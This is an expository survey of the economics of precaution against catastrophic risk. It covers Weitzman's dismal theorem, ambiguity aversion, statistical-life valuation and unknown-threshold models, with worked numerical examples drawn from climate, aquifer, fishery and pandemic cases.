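Higher-order effects, beyond variance, can account for most of the reason to prepare for a risk. With logarithmic utility, the even gamble raises the average value of an extra unit of income by about 4 percent, and the rare disaster raises it by 19 percent. Variance accounts for 4 percentage points of the increase in each case. A regulator who looked only at the average and variance would therefore miss nearly four-fifths of the reason to prepare for the disaster.

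### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The saver's disaster has a known size and probability, but *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) examines the case where people must infer the chances of extreme losses from limited data.

His model concerns the logarithm of future consumption, ln C. With constant γ, the value of an extra unit of consumption is C^(−γ), which grows exponentially as ln C falls. If ln C has a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the probability of extreme losses falls faster than this value grows, so the average value of an extra unit is finite.

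But people don't know the standard deviation and have to estimate it from a finite number of observations. Averaging over all the standard deviations that remain possible turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. This has a *fat tail*, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The value of an extra unit now grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average value is infinite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. It holds for any positive γ and any finite amount of data, because disasters are too rare for people to work out their probability from the data.

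Taken literally, the result means that society should give up almost all consumption today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman did not recommend that, and instead set a floor under consumption based on λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. With a γ of 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of current consumption. If λ is 100, roughly what studies of individual lives imply, the floor is about 1 percent. Weitzman thought λ was presumably much higher for a whole civilization.

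The floor removes the infinity, but the answer still depends heavily on λ, and we have no experience from which to determine the right value. In Weitzman's example, where γ is 2 and λ is 1,000, society would pay 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With a λ of 100, the same formula gives 33 percent.

Weitzman described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" for dangers with potentially unlimited losses. It does not apply where the possible damage is limited to a small part of what society has, or where people have strong prior reasons to rule out the worst outcomes. He thought natural selection provided such reasons for genetically modified crops, because countless mutations had already occurred in nature. For asteroids, he pointed to the record of past collisions. He included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of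 other possible catastrophes on the scale of climate change, but considered climate change more worrying.

### Bounded utility

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when eliminating them costs too much.

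Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed how much results change when the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit. He compared two distributions of warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gives a 1.7 percent chance of more than 20°C, while the thin-tailed one gives less than 0.005 percent. In his model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level. He then assumed that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at some temperature.

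The table uses his set-up with γ = 2 and several such limits. Each entry is the average value of an extra unit of consumption, where the value with no warming is 1.

| Value stops rising at | Consumption lost by then | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 5°C, the thin tail gives the stronger case for action because it assigns more probability to serious but not extreme warming. This confirms Pindyck's point that a fat tail alone does not determine the policy. It also supports Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary bounds, since moving the limit from 5 to 20°C more than doubles the fat-tail figure, while the thin-tail figure barely changes once the limit is above 10°C.

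Later studies split the same way. Conte and Kelly (2021) report that Costello and colleagues found society would pay 3 to 5 percent of consumption to eliminate climate damage, whether they capped warming at 20 or 50°C. But Costello and colleagues assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only a fifth of output. Newbold and Daigneault set a minimum level of consumption instead. In their model, society would pay 10 percent of consumption a year if the minimum was 0.5 percent of current consumption, and 99 percent if it was one ten-millionth.

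Conte and Kelly cite an estimate that an economy without carbon emissions would cost 7.4 percent of world output. If society should pay even 10 percent, it should eliminate emissions, and an infinite figure would lead to much the same policy. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, which is probably the best way to defend those ideas.

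### How fat the tail has to be

Nordhaus also derived a simpler version of the theorem, in which the chance of very low consumption follows a power law. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is then infinite only if γ is high enough relative to the exponent, so a fat tail alone does not make it infinite. This differs from Weitzman's result because a power law in consumption is an exponential tail in ln C, the variable Weitzman uses, and he would count that tail as thin.

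Nordhaus estimated the exponent from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Most of his estimates were around 4, but those for the worst declines were about 2.3. He took 3 as a representative value and concluded that γ would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists usually assume. This threshold seems to be one too high. His estimates describe cumulative probabilities, while his condition uses the probability density, so an exponent of 3 requires a γ of only 3. For the worst declines, a γ of about 2.3 would be enough. The evidence against the theorem is therefore weaker than he suggested, and national declines may be a poor guide to a global catastrophe.

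### Finite willingness to pay

Even if the first unit sent to the future has infinite value, society should keep some consumption for today. Larry Karp made this point for a safe asset, one with a certain return. Savings in such an asset guarantee a minimum level of future consumption, so further units have only finite value. Someone who saved more than half of their consumption would be poorer today than in the worst possible future, so they should never save more than half.

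Most precautions are less reliable than that. Conte and Kelly describe a result by Horowitz and Lange in which society keeps some consumption for itself if a technology is likely enough to work in the worst outcomes. As that likelihood falls, the optimal sacrifice grows until society gives up all its consumption. This is an extreme case of the earlier exception, where doubt about a precaution's effectiveness raised spending because people had little else to rely on.

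The worst outcomes, however, are no reason to adopt a measure that can do nothing about them. Nordhaus noted that the dismal theorem contains no policy. For example, an asteroid that nobody can deflect may account for most of the expected loss without affecting what a government should do.

More data never makes Weitzman's tail thin, but it can thin the tail enough to make corrections possible. In a climate model by Kelly and Tan, a planner who is unsure about feedbacks cuts emissions more at first than one who knows them. Within a few decades, observed temperatures lead the unsure planner to consider the extreme possibilities much less likely, and the two planners' policies become similar. Learning helps in this way only if warnings arrive while there is still time to change policy.

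Weitzman thought his theorem might make a separate theory of ambiguity aversion unnecessary for open-ended catastrophes, because expected utility already penalizes unknown parameters so heavily. His argument depends entirely on the tail of the distribution, so it gives no extra weight to disagreement about the probability of a loss whose size is known.

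## Precaution when the probabilities are themselves in doubt

Suppose one lottery pays a prize with a probability of exactly one half. In another, the probability is equally likely to be one quarter or three quarters. The overall chance of winning is the same, so the two lotteries have the same expected utility, but many people prefer the first. Daniel Ellsberg drew attention to choices like this in 1961, and they remain the standard evidence for ambiguity aversion.

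Some economists think governments should share this attitude when experts disagree. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni (2017), in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, object to averaging the experts' forecasts into one, because the planner then treats their disagreement like a known risk. They acknowledge that the case for departing from expected utility is contested, but don't consider it irrational to do so when information is this poor.

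Henry and Henry argue that scientific knowledge often does not provide a single probability. Most of the physical models behind the climate forecasts they discuss are deterministic, and researchers get different forecasts by calibrating the models differently. The results give a range for the probability of an outcome but no reason to pick one number within it.

In their numerical example, one theory gives a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 5 percent chance of a windfall, and another theory reverses the two figures. An investment that loses 110 in a catastrophe, gains 110 from a windfall, and has smaller losses and gains otherwise is worth 4 on average under the first theory and −4 under the second. A hedged version is worth −4.5 under both. The hedge removes all the ambiguity, but it costs so much that even a risk-neutral planner who considered only the worse theory would prefer the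 original investment.

### Two decision rules

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The planner judges each action a by the model that makes it look worst and picks the action with the best result:

max over a of [ min over P in M of E_P u(a) ].

Here M is the set of models the planner takes seriously, and E_P is an average under model P. The rule does not weight the models, so a far-fetched model in the set counts as much as a well-supported one.

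The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, keeps the weights. The planner chooses a to maximize

Σ q_θ φ(E_θ u(a)),

where q_θ is the weight on model θ and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is expected utility. If φ is concave, the planner dislikes differences between the models' predictions, much as a risk-averse person dislikes variable consumption. Maxmin is the limit as this dislike becomes infinite.

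Suppose two equally credible models put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 and 18 percent. The table compares four safety measures. Its last two columns give the known probability that an ambiguity-averse planner would consider equally bad. The smooth column uses φ(x) = −e^(−10x), with the catastrophe lowering utility by one unit.

| Chance of catastrophe in the two models | Average | Smooth model | Maxmin |
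|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 18% (no measure) | 10% | 12.9% | 18% |
| 2% and 8% | 5% | 5.4% | 8% |
| 1% and 9% | 5% | 5.8% | 9% |
| 0% and 10% | 5% | 6.2% | 10% |
| 0% and 18% | 9% | 12.6% | 18% |

If the three measures that cut the average probability to 5 percent cost the same, an expected-utility planner is indifferent between them. An ambiguity-averse planner prefers the one that leaves the two models' probabilities at 2 and 8 percent, because it reduces the risk most under the more pessimistic model. The ambiguity-averse planner also values all three measures more highly than the expected-utility planner does, because each narrows the gap between the models' probabilities.

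The measure in the last row eliminates the danger if it was small and does nothing if it was large. It cuts the average risk by 1 percentage point, but it is worth only as much as a 0.3-point cut in a known risk under the smooth model, and nothing under maxmin. Ambiguity aversion can therefore reduce what a planner will pay for safety.

### Insurance and self-protection

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, found a similar split. In their model, an ambiguity-averse person acts like an expected-utility maximizer who thinks the loss is more likely. This makes insurance, and anything else that reduces the size of the loss, more attractive. But if an effort lowers the probability of the loss by the same amount whichever probability model is correct, the person spends less on it.

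As under expected utility, the obstacle is the cost of the effort, because someone who puts more weight on the loss also puts more weight on being poor when they have to pay for the effort. The table uses the 2 and 18 percent models and a person with logarithmic utility, wealth of 100, and a possible loss of 90. It shows what they would pay, at the margin, for two measures that each cut the average probability by 1 percentage point. The smooth planner has the same φ as before, again with the loss scaled to one unit of utility.

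| Measure | Expected utility | Smooth model | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance by 1 point in both models | 1.21 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Cuts the chance by a tenth in both models | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.58 |

The second row illustrates Arthur Snow's 2011 result that ambiguity aversion raises self-protection if effort reduces the probability of loss by the same proportion in every model. Alary and colleagues point out that this is consistent with their own result, because a proportional cut lowers the probability by a larger amount in the pessimistic model. Their result holds only if the doubt concerns just the probability of the one loss, absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, and the loss leaves the person poor enough to need money more than they otherwise would.

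The effect of ambiguity aversion on self-protection also depends on when people pay for it. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* studies effort made before the period of danger and finds plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion raises self-protection. As in Menegatti's two-period model, money spent today does not make the person poorer after the loss.

### The value of a statistical life

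Governments often use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safety. If 100,000 people would each pay 50 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay 5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is 5 million.

Treich (2010) showed in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* that ambiguity aversion raises the value of a statistical life if an extra unit of wealth is worth more to someone alive than dead. An ambiguity-averse person acts as though the risk of death were higher, and someone who expects to die has less reason to hold on to their money. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. Alary and colleagues' model gives the opposite result for an equal cut because the victim survives but is poorer, and so needs the money more.

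The effect is usually small. If money is worth nothing after death, doubling the perceived risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000 raises the value of a statistical life by only about 0.01 percent. Treich concluded that ambiguity aversion could not justify the substantial "ambiguity premium" that environmental policy seems to include.

He compared an ambiguous risk with a known one. *The value of a statistical life under changes in ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey, 2019) compares two ambiguous risks and finds that the value of a statistical life can be lower under the more ambiguous one. In the paper's example, the risk of death is 20 percentage points above or below its average with equal odds. In the more ambiguous case, it is still 20 points above half the time, but otherwise it is either 10 or 50 points below. Because the extra spread is all on the favorable side, a sufficiently ambiguity-averse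 person pays less for safety.

Bleichrodt and colleagues also note that people often prefer ambiguity when a loss is unlikely, as is the case for most risks of death. A government that wanted to copy its citizens' attitudes might then have to give less weight to disagreement among experts.

### Catastrophic climate risk

Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni examine a planner who pays today to make a climate catastrophe less likely. They measure disagreement among experts by the variance of the experts' probabilities, and their main result depends on how this variance changes as emissions fall.

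Absolute ambiguity aversion is defined as −φ''/φ', by analogy with absolute risk aversion. If it is constant, ambiguity aversion justifies deeper emissions cuts when cutting emissions reduces disagreement among experts, and shallower cuts when it increases disagreement. If absolute ambiguity aversion falls as expected utility rises, deeper cuts are justified even when disagreement stays the same. With the usual constant-relative-aversion functions, however, it falls only if relative risk aversion (γ) is below 1. Most economists put γ above 1, so the case for stricter policy rests mainly on whether cuts reduce disagreement among experts.

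Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues asked 12 climate scientists how likely the Atlantic circulation that carries heat northward was to collapse at different levels of warming. Four put the chance at 5 percent or more for 2°C. For 6°C, two put it at 90 percent, while three of the 11 who answered gave collapse no chance at any temperature. The experts disagree more about this catastrophe at higher temperatures, so limiting warming also reduces how much they disagree.

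Berger and colleagues then added the collapse to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. They assumed it would reduce output by 20 percent in every year after 2100, a figure they call "rather speculative". In the table, μ is relative ambiguity aversion, and a planner is neutral toward ambiguity when μ equals γ. Each figure is the reduction in cumulative emissions from 2010 to 2100, compared with a model without the collapse.

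| | Neutral toward ambiguity | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 15% | 19% |
| γ = 4 | 23% | 27% |

Most of the extra effort comes from including the catastrophe, since even a planner who is neutral toward both risk and ambiguity cuts emissions by 13 percent. Ambiguity aversion adds about 4 percentage points in each row.

The effect of raising μ depends heavily on the size of the loss. With γ at 4, raising μ from 0 to 10 cuts emissions by 8.1 percent in the standard case, but by 1.3 percent if the catastrophe costs 10 percent of output and by 19.8 percent if it costs 30 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of ambiguity aversion, because they start from μ = 0 and a planner whose μ is below γ likes ambiguity. Few estimates of μ exist, so it is hard to say which planner a government should imitate.

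### Learning can make ambiguity worse

Berger and colleagues leave out learning, which works differently when a planner has several models. Evidence that identifies the right model removes ambiguity, but evidence whose meaning is disputed can add to it.

Suppose everyone agrees that a product has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, but scientists disagree about how to read an upcoming test. One group thinks it works like the test in the earlier Bayes' rule example, where a flag raised the chance of harm to 31 percent and a clean result lowered it to 2.7 percent. Another group reads the results the other way round. Whatever the test shows, a planner who takes both groups seriously goes from exactly 10 percent to a range of 2.7 to 31 percent. Seismologists might disagree in the same way about a quiet fault, which could be safe or building up strain.

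Now suppose that releasing the product yields 10 if it is harmless and −60 if it is harmful. Before the test, release has an expected value of 3, so a risk-neutral maxmin planner intends to release the product whatever the result. After the test, its expected value under the worst model is about −11.5, so the planner refuses. The planner knows in advance that they will abandon their plan whatever the result.

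This weakens the case for waiting to learn. Free information never harms a planner who maximizes expected utility, but this planner would pay to avoid the test. A planner who foresaw the problem would release the product before the results arrived, even if the release was irreversible. Committing to a plan in advance would solve the problem, but governments find that difficult, and a new government may not feel bound by the old one's commitment.

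### Optimists and pessimists

*Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* studies irreversible decisions by people who differ in how optimistic they are. The precautionary principle applies more often when the decision-maker is moderately optimistic, when research is better at reducing uncertainty, and when the same person decides in both periods. Elected decision-makers apply it less often than would be best for society.

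The earlier release example suggests an explanation for the result for moderate optimists. The product in that example pays 10 this year and either 10 or −60 next year. Suppose people ignore the probabilities and judge each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. Those who put more than 83 percent of the weight on the best outcome release the product immediately, even if a study is about to settle the question, while those who put less than 71 percent on it hold back even if no study is coming. Only people between these levels wait because they expect to learn.

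Weighting schemes like this one resemble rank-dependent utility theories, in which the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possibilities. Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, reports that most studies find people overweight both extremes but are pessimistic over most of the range. He expects this to matter little for ordinary, symmetric risks, because economists' estimates of risk aversion based on people's choices already include some of the pessimism. It matters more when there is a small chance of a severe loss.

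### Possibilities missing from the model

Even a maxmin planner considers only the outcomes they have listed. Quiggin, who later developed the argument with Simon Grant, argues for precaution because such lists leave outcomes out. His "incompleteness hypothesis" is that formal models omit relevant possibilities, that the omissions generally make estimates too optimistic, and that the errors are larger for problems people understand less well.

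For example, suppose a familiar technology has an estimated net benefit of 10 and a new one has an estimated net benefit of 15. If analysts have overestimated the first by 1 and the second by 8, the familiar technology is worth 9 and the new one 7, so choosing the higher estimate leads to the worse option. Quiggin therefore treats the precautionary principle as a constraint on how governments make decisions, rather than a rule for which option to choose. The constraint is meant to correct a bias in favor of poorly understood options.

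His evidence comes partly from large investment projects, whose planners tend to overestimate returns when they work from a single best projection. Such projections leave out unlikely failures and several things going wrong together. It is less clear whether the same bias affects a careful analysis of a new technology. Analysts can also fail to foresee benefits, and a regulator who corrected only for missing harms would introduce another bias. Nor does the hypothesis provide a way to calculate the size of the correction, since anyone who knew what the model had left out could add it to the model.

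In *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021) distinguish between risk within a model, ambiguity about which model to use, and the possibility that all the models are misspecified. The planner's aversion to uncertainty determines how much each affects policy.

### Precautions are ambiguous too

The main reply to all these arguments is that nobody fully understands the consequences of precaution either. In Quiggin's example, restricting nuclear power might lead to more electricity from coal, and the dangers of both are poorly understood. In Henry and Henry's climate example, the planner can switch from coal to gas or pay for research into cleaner energy. The benefits of switching depend on how much emissions affect the climate, and the benefits of research also depend on whether it succeeds, so the precautionary options are generally ambiguous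 compared with business as usual.

Ambiguity aversion can favor leaving a danger in place when the precaution's own risk is more uncertain. Suppose a pesticide has an 8 or 12 percent chance of causing a disaster, depending on the model, while banning it has a 1 or 15 percent chance of causing an equally bad one. Weighting the models equally gives averages of 10 and 8 percent, so an expected-utility planner imposes the ban. A maxmin planner compares the worst cases, 12 and 15 percent, and keeps the pesticide.

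*Do You Trust Your Insurer?* finds the same pattern in private decisions. When people are unsure how likely an insurer is to pay, those who are more averse to ambiguity buy less insurance. A regulator who cites ambiguity to justify a precaution therefore has to show either that the precaution's effects are better understood than the danger, or that the precaution does the most good in the models where the danger is greatest.

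## Unknown catastrophic thresholds

A coastal aquifer can supply a town for decades while its water level falls. At some point the level gets low enough for seawater to enter and ruin the aquifer, but nobody knows in advance what that level is. Economists call the critical level a threshold and the abrupt change that follows a regime shift. Every unit of exposure does the same damage in the toxic-good model, whereas with a threshold most units do none and one does nearly all of it.

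### Hazard rates and fixed thresholds

Economists model such dangers in two main ways. The first is a hazard-rate model, in which the level of a stock, such as pollution, determines the annual chance of a catastrophe. Cropper introduced this approach in 1976, and Clarke and Reed developed it in 1994. The catastrophe can happen whether pollution is rising, falling or steady, so no level is completely safe.

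In an unknown-threshold model, catastrophe happens as soon as the stock passes a fixed level that nobody knows. *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) applied this approach to aquifers. A level that society has already survived remains safe, and each further step without a catastrophe shows that the threshold lies beyond it. For AI, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) similarly distinguishes state hazard, which accrues per month of having a system of a given capability, from step hazard, which accrues per unit of capability gained. Whether AI has a threshold is a separate question.

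### When to stop advancing

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to S, benefits are proportional to the level s, and crossing the threshold destroys everything. A risk-neutral planner who advances to s and stops avoids the catastrophe with probability (S − s)/S, so the expected value is proportional to

s(S − s).

The expected payoff is highest when stopping at S/2. If S is 100, stopping at 50 gives an even chance of keeping 50, which is worth 25 on average. Stopping at 40 or 60 is worth 24 on average.

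A planner who is already past the halfway point should stay at the current level. If the planner has safely reached 70, the threshold must lie in the remaining 30 units. One more unit adds 1 to the benefit but has a 1 in 30 chance of destroying the existing benefit of 70, an expected loss of 2.3. Retreating to 50 would give up 20 without reducing the risk.

Surviving to a higher level changes the planner's beliefs but not the plan. The probability that level 50 is safe is 50 percent at the start and 71 percent once the planner has reached level 30 safely. The planner still stops at 50, because the original plan already accounted for the possibility of reaching 30 safely.

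The model so far assumes that society has nothing to lose at level zero. If society instead starts with something worth v that the catastrophe would also destroy, the expected value is proportional to (v + s)(S − s). The best stopping point falls to (S − v)/2, or to zero if v is at least S.

| Value at level zero | Stopping point | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
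| 20 | 40 | 40% | 36 |
| 60 | 20 | 20% | 64 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The accepted risks are large because the planner is risk-neutral. A planner who starts with nothing and has a relative risk aversion (γ) of 0.5 stops at a third of S instead of half. If γ is 1 or above, a planner who starts with anything never advances, because losing everything is infinitely bad for them. Nordhaus objected to the same assumption in Weitzman's theorem.

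The hazard-rate model can give the same stopping point for a different reason. Suppose the annual hazard rises with the square of the level s, reaching 2.5 percent at 50 and 10 percent at 100. If the annual benefit equals s and the discount factor (β) is about 0.976, the best level is again 50.

| | Unknown threshold | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner starts at 20 | Advances to 50 | Advances to 50 |
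| Planner starts at 80 | Stays at 80 | Cuts back to 50 |
| Chance of catastrophe in 50 years at level 50 | None, if 50 has proved safe | About 72% |

A planner who inherits a high level of exposure needs to know which model applies, because staying at that level is safe in one model but carries a continuing risk of catastrophe in the other.

### A range of resting points

Without uncertainty, the water level in Tsur and Zemel's aquifer converges to a single best level from any starting point. With an unknown threshold, that level becomes a range. If the water starts above the range, the town pumps it down to the upper edge. If it starts below, the town lets it recover to the lower edge. Inside the range, the town pumps only as much as rain replaces. It would gain from pumping more if it knew where the threshold was, but the expected loss from crossing an unknown one is too large.

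Two towns with identical aquifers can settle at different levels because they started at different levels. A town that stops before the threshold does not learn how much further it could have gone, so the towns may never find out whether they were too cautious.

The width of the range depends on the size of the loss. *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity Loss and Ecological Events*, by Tsur and Zemel, considers a catastrophe that imposes a fixed penalty and prevents any further advance but leaves society at the level it had reached. In the earlier example with S at 100, a penalty of 30 would move the stopping point from 50 to 70.

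More uncertainty about the threshold does not always justify more caution. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a certain distance of 50, and crossing it destroys everything. If the distance is 10, the planner stops at 40, the highest level certain to be safe. If it is about 17, they stop at 33. But if it is 50, they go back up to 50, because staying completely safe would mean giving up everything. Brozović and Schlenker found the same pattern in a model of an ecosystem. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) summarizes the finding as precaution first rising with the variance, then falling when it sacrifices too much for a small reduction in risk.

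### Collapse or slower growth

The best policy also depends on what is left after the regime shift. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener study a manager who harvests a resource such as a fish stock and sells the catch at a constant price. A larger stock corresponds to lower exposure. The regime shift either wipes out the stock or only slows its growth. The hazard rate of the shift is either constant or lower when the stock is larger.

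Without the threat of a regime shift, the manager keeps the stock at the size where leaving one more fish in the sea adds as much growth as selling it would earn in interest. This condition is G′ = r, where G is the growth of the stock, G′ is the extra growth from one more fish, and r is the interest rate. The table shows how a possible regime shift changes the condition. In the table, λ is the hazard rate, λ′ is its change per extra fish (zero or negative), V is the value of the stock after the shift, and p is the price. Because each extra fish adds less growth as the stock gets larger, a higher right-hand side means a smaller stock.

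| | Management cannot affect the hazard | Management can affect the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Stock collapses | G′ = r + λ: more fishing | G′ = r + λ + λ′G/(r + λ): either direction |
| Growth slows | G′ = r: no change | G′ = r + λ′(G − rV/p)/(r + λ): less fishing |

When a fish stock may collapse and the manager can do nothing about it, the risk leads the manager to catch and sell more fish now rather than fewer. The chance of losing the fish left in the sea lowers their present value, just as a higher interest rate would.

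If the shift only slows growth, the fish survive it and the manager can still sell them at the same price, so the manager has no reason to catch them early. If the hazard is constant, the manager has no reason to save them either and can wait to adjust until the shift happens. But if a larger stock makes the shift less likely, the manager has a clear reason to fish less.

When the stock may collapse and the manager can influence the hazard, the two motives conflict. The example below uses growth functions like the paper's illustrative ones. The sea can hold 100 units of fish, or 75 after growth slows, and the interest rate is 5 percent. With no threat, the manager keeps the stock at 47.5 units. In every column, the hazard is about 5 percent a year at a stock of 50. As the stock rises from an empty sea to a full one, the hazard falls from 5.75 to 4.75 percent in the second column and from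 20 percent to zero in the third.

| Stock kept | Constant hazard | Slightly lower with more fish | Much lower with more fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock may collapse | 45.0 | 46.3 | 66.8 |
| Growth may slow | 47.5 | 47.8 | 52.8 |

When a possible shift would destroy the whole stock, a manager who can prevent it has the strongest reason for precaution, but one who cannot has the strongest reason to use the stock up early.

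Polasky and colleagues present the bottom-right case as a new justification for the precautionary principle. It requires a safety measure that works, but no particular degree of prudence. The "no change" result is more fragile because it depends on a constant price. If fish became scarcer and more expensive after the shift, each fish left in the sea would be worth more, so the manager would leave more of them there even when unable to influence the hazard.

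The model also leaves out learning, since the manager knows the hazard rate from the start. The meaning of "endogenous" risk varies across this literature. Polasky and colleagues call a risk endogenous if the hazard depends on the stock, while Tsur and Zemel reserve the word for an unknown threshold.

### When harm comes long after the threshold

Liski and Salanié (2026) argue in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* that unknown-threshold and hazard-rate models both make an extreme assumption about the past. In an unknown-threshold model, a planner who has seen no catastrophe can be sure they have not triggered one. Liski and Salanié interpret the hazard-rate model as one in which the catastrophe is already on its way and only its date is uncertain. Many real cases lie in between. For example, the Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the point at which it will melt, and nobody would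 know yet.

Their planner observes the catastrophe but not when it was triggered. They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier exposure has already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, society jumps straight to 50, and harm follows a crossing after ten years on average. The legacy, or the probability that the threshold has already been crossed, is 50 percent just after the jump. If no harm occurs, it falls to 27 percent after ten years and 12 percent after twenty. Staying at 50 carries a risk of about 5 percent in the first year, and the risk declines only gradually. If society had instead climbed to 50 by one unit a year without harm, the legacy on arrival would be only 17 percent, because a crossing at most of the earlier steps would probably have caused harm already.

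A delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe can also make the planner more reckless. In the earlier example, where crossing destroys everything and β is about 0.976, an average delay of ten years moves the stopping point from 50 to about 62. If the delay averages about 40 years or more, the planner goes to 100 and triggers the catastrophe for certain. This happens because the benefits come immediately, the loss is far off, and retreating after crossing the threshold would not reduce the loss.

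In Liski and Salanié's general model, retreat may help, because the damage depends on the level of the stock when the catastrophe arrives. When a planner stops after a steady advance, the gain from one more unit equals

k × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′].

Here π is the legacy, h is the chance that the next unit crosses the threshold if society has not crossed it already, D is the damage, and D′ is the extra damage from arriving at the catastrophe with one more unit. The factor k is below 1 because the damage comes later. The planner worries only about triggering a catastrophe if π is zero, and only about making it worse if π is one.

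If cutting exposure does little to reduce the damage, a higher legacy makes the planner advance further, because they may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. In one simulation of a pandemic that may overwhelm the health system, a planner would stop at 50 infections (in the model's units) if they knew they had not triggered the collapse, and at 110 if they knew they had. Uncertain planners stop in between, at a higher level if their legacy is higher.

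If lower exposure greatly reduces the damage, a higher legacy makes the planner more cautious. In another simulation, infections start at 230 and the planner places more weight on lives. The planner imposes a complete lockdown, which lasts longer when the legacy is higher. If the collapse does not happen, the planner relaxes the lockdown and eventually lets infections rise back to 230, but no higher.

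The belief that it may already be too late can therefore justify either response. A planner has to know whether restraint would still reduce the harm, which depends on the kind of catastrophe as well as its probability.

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a related problem in which passing an unknown tipping point raises the probability of a catastrophe without making it immediate. They find that surviving past actions is good news about where the tipping point lies, but they call this a "pseudo-learning effect". This effect adds to an irreversibility effect, which is present even when the planner knows where the tipping point is.

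*Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020) places the delay before the threshold instead of after it. In its climate example, high temperatures gradually build up stress in the environment, and the stress triggers the catastrophe. The catastrophe may come even after temperatures have stabilized (Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Adding realism to risks*, 2019). A government that stops warming at a level it has survived so far may still have to reverse some of the warming, but the delay also gives it time to do so.

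The chance that the catastrophe ever happens can then be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the path society took. Learning is still immediate in this model, because the catastrophe begins as soon as stress passes the threshold. So unlike Liski and Salanié's planner, a planner who has seen no catastrophe yet knows they can still prevent it.

### Thresholds in climate models

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds unknown temperature thresholds to a numerical model of the climate and the economy. Crossing one makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide or weakens the natural processes that remove carbon from the air, rather than directly destroying output. The planner chooses emissions knowing that temperatures already reached are safe.

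In their simulations, possible tipping points raised the optimal carbon tax, by a growing amount over time, and lowered peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Polasky and colleagues also found that optimal policy is more cautious when a potential shift would change the system's dynamics and policy can make that shift less likely. The size of the effect depends on assumptions about the threshold and what lies beyond it, neither of which anyone has observed.

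Liski and Salanié question the assumption that learning is immediate. They cite Roe and Baker, who argue that delays in climate feedbacks will keep scientists from learning the true nature of the problem for decades. Recently reached temperatures may therefore be less safe than a planner in a model with immediate learning believes. Correcting this belief would not necessarily lower emissions, because the effect of a legacy depends on how much emissions cuts can still reduce the damage.

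### Thresholds that many countries share

All of these models have a single planner. Now suppose ten countries each choose their own exposure and keep the benefits, but all of them lose everything if their combined exposure crosses a shared threshold. If they know the threshold is 50, they can each safely choose 5. No country then gains by choosing more, because it would lose its own share too. They still have to trust each other, since a country that expects the rest to overshoot has no reason to hold back.

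An uncertain threshold weakens this deterrent. A country that uses one more unit gets the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the expected loss. The table compares the total exposure a single planner would choose with the total ten self-interested countries would reach, even if each expected the others to be as careful as their own interests allowed.

| Possible locations of the threshold | Single planner | Chance of catastrophe | Ten countries | Chance of catastrophe |
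|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 to 52 | 48 | 0% | 48 | 0% |
| 40 to 60 | 40 | 0% | 55 | 73% |
| 20 to 80 | 40 | 33% | 73 | 88% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50% | 91 | 91% |

The countries stay within the safe range only if they know the threshold to within about 2.4 units on either side of 50. A single planner would stay within it even if the uncertainty were up to about 17 units on either side.

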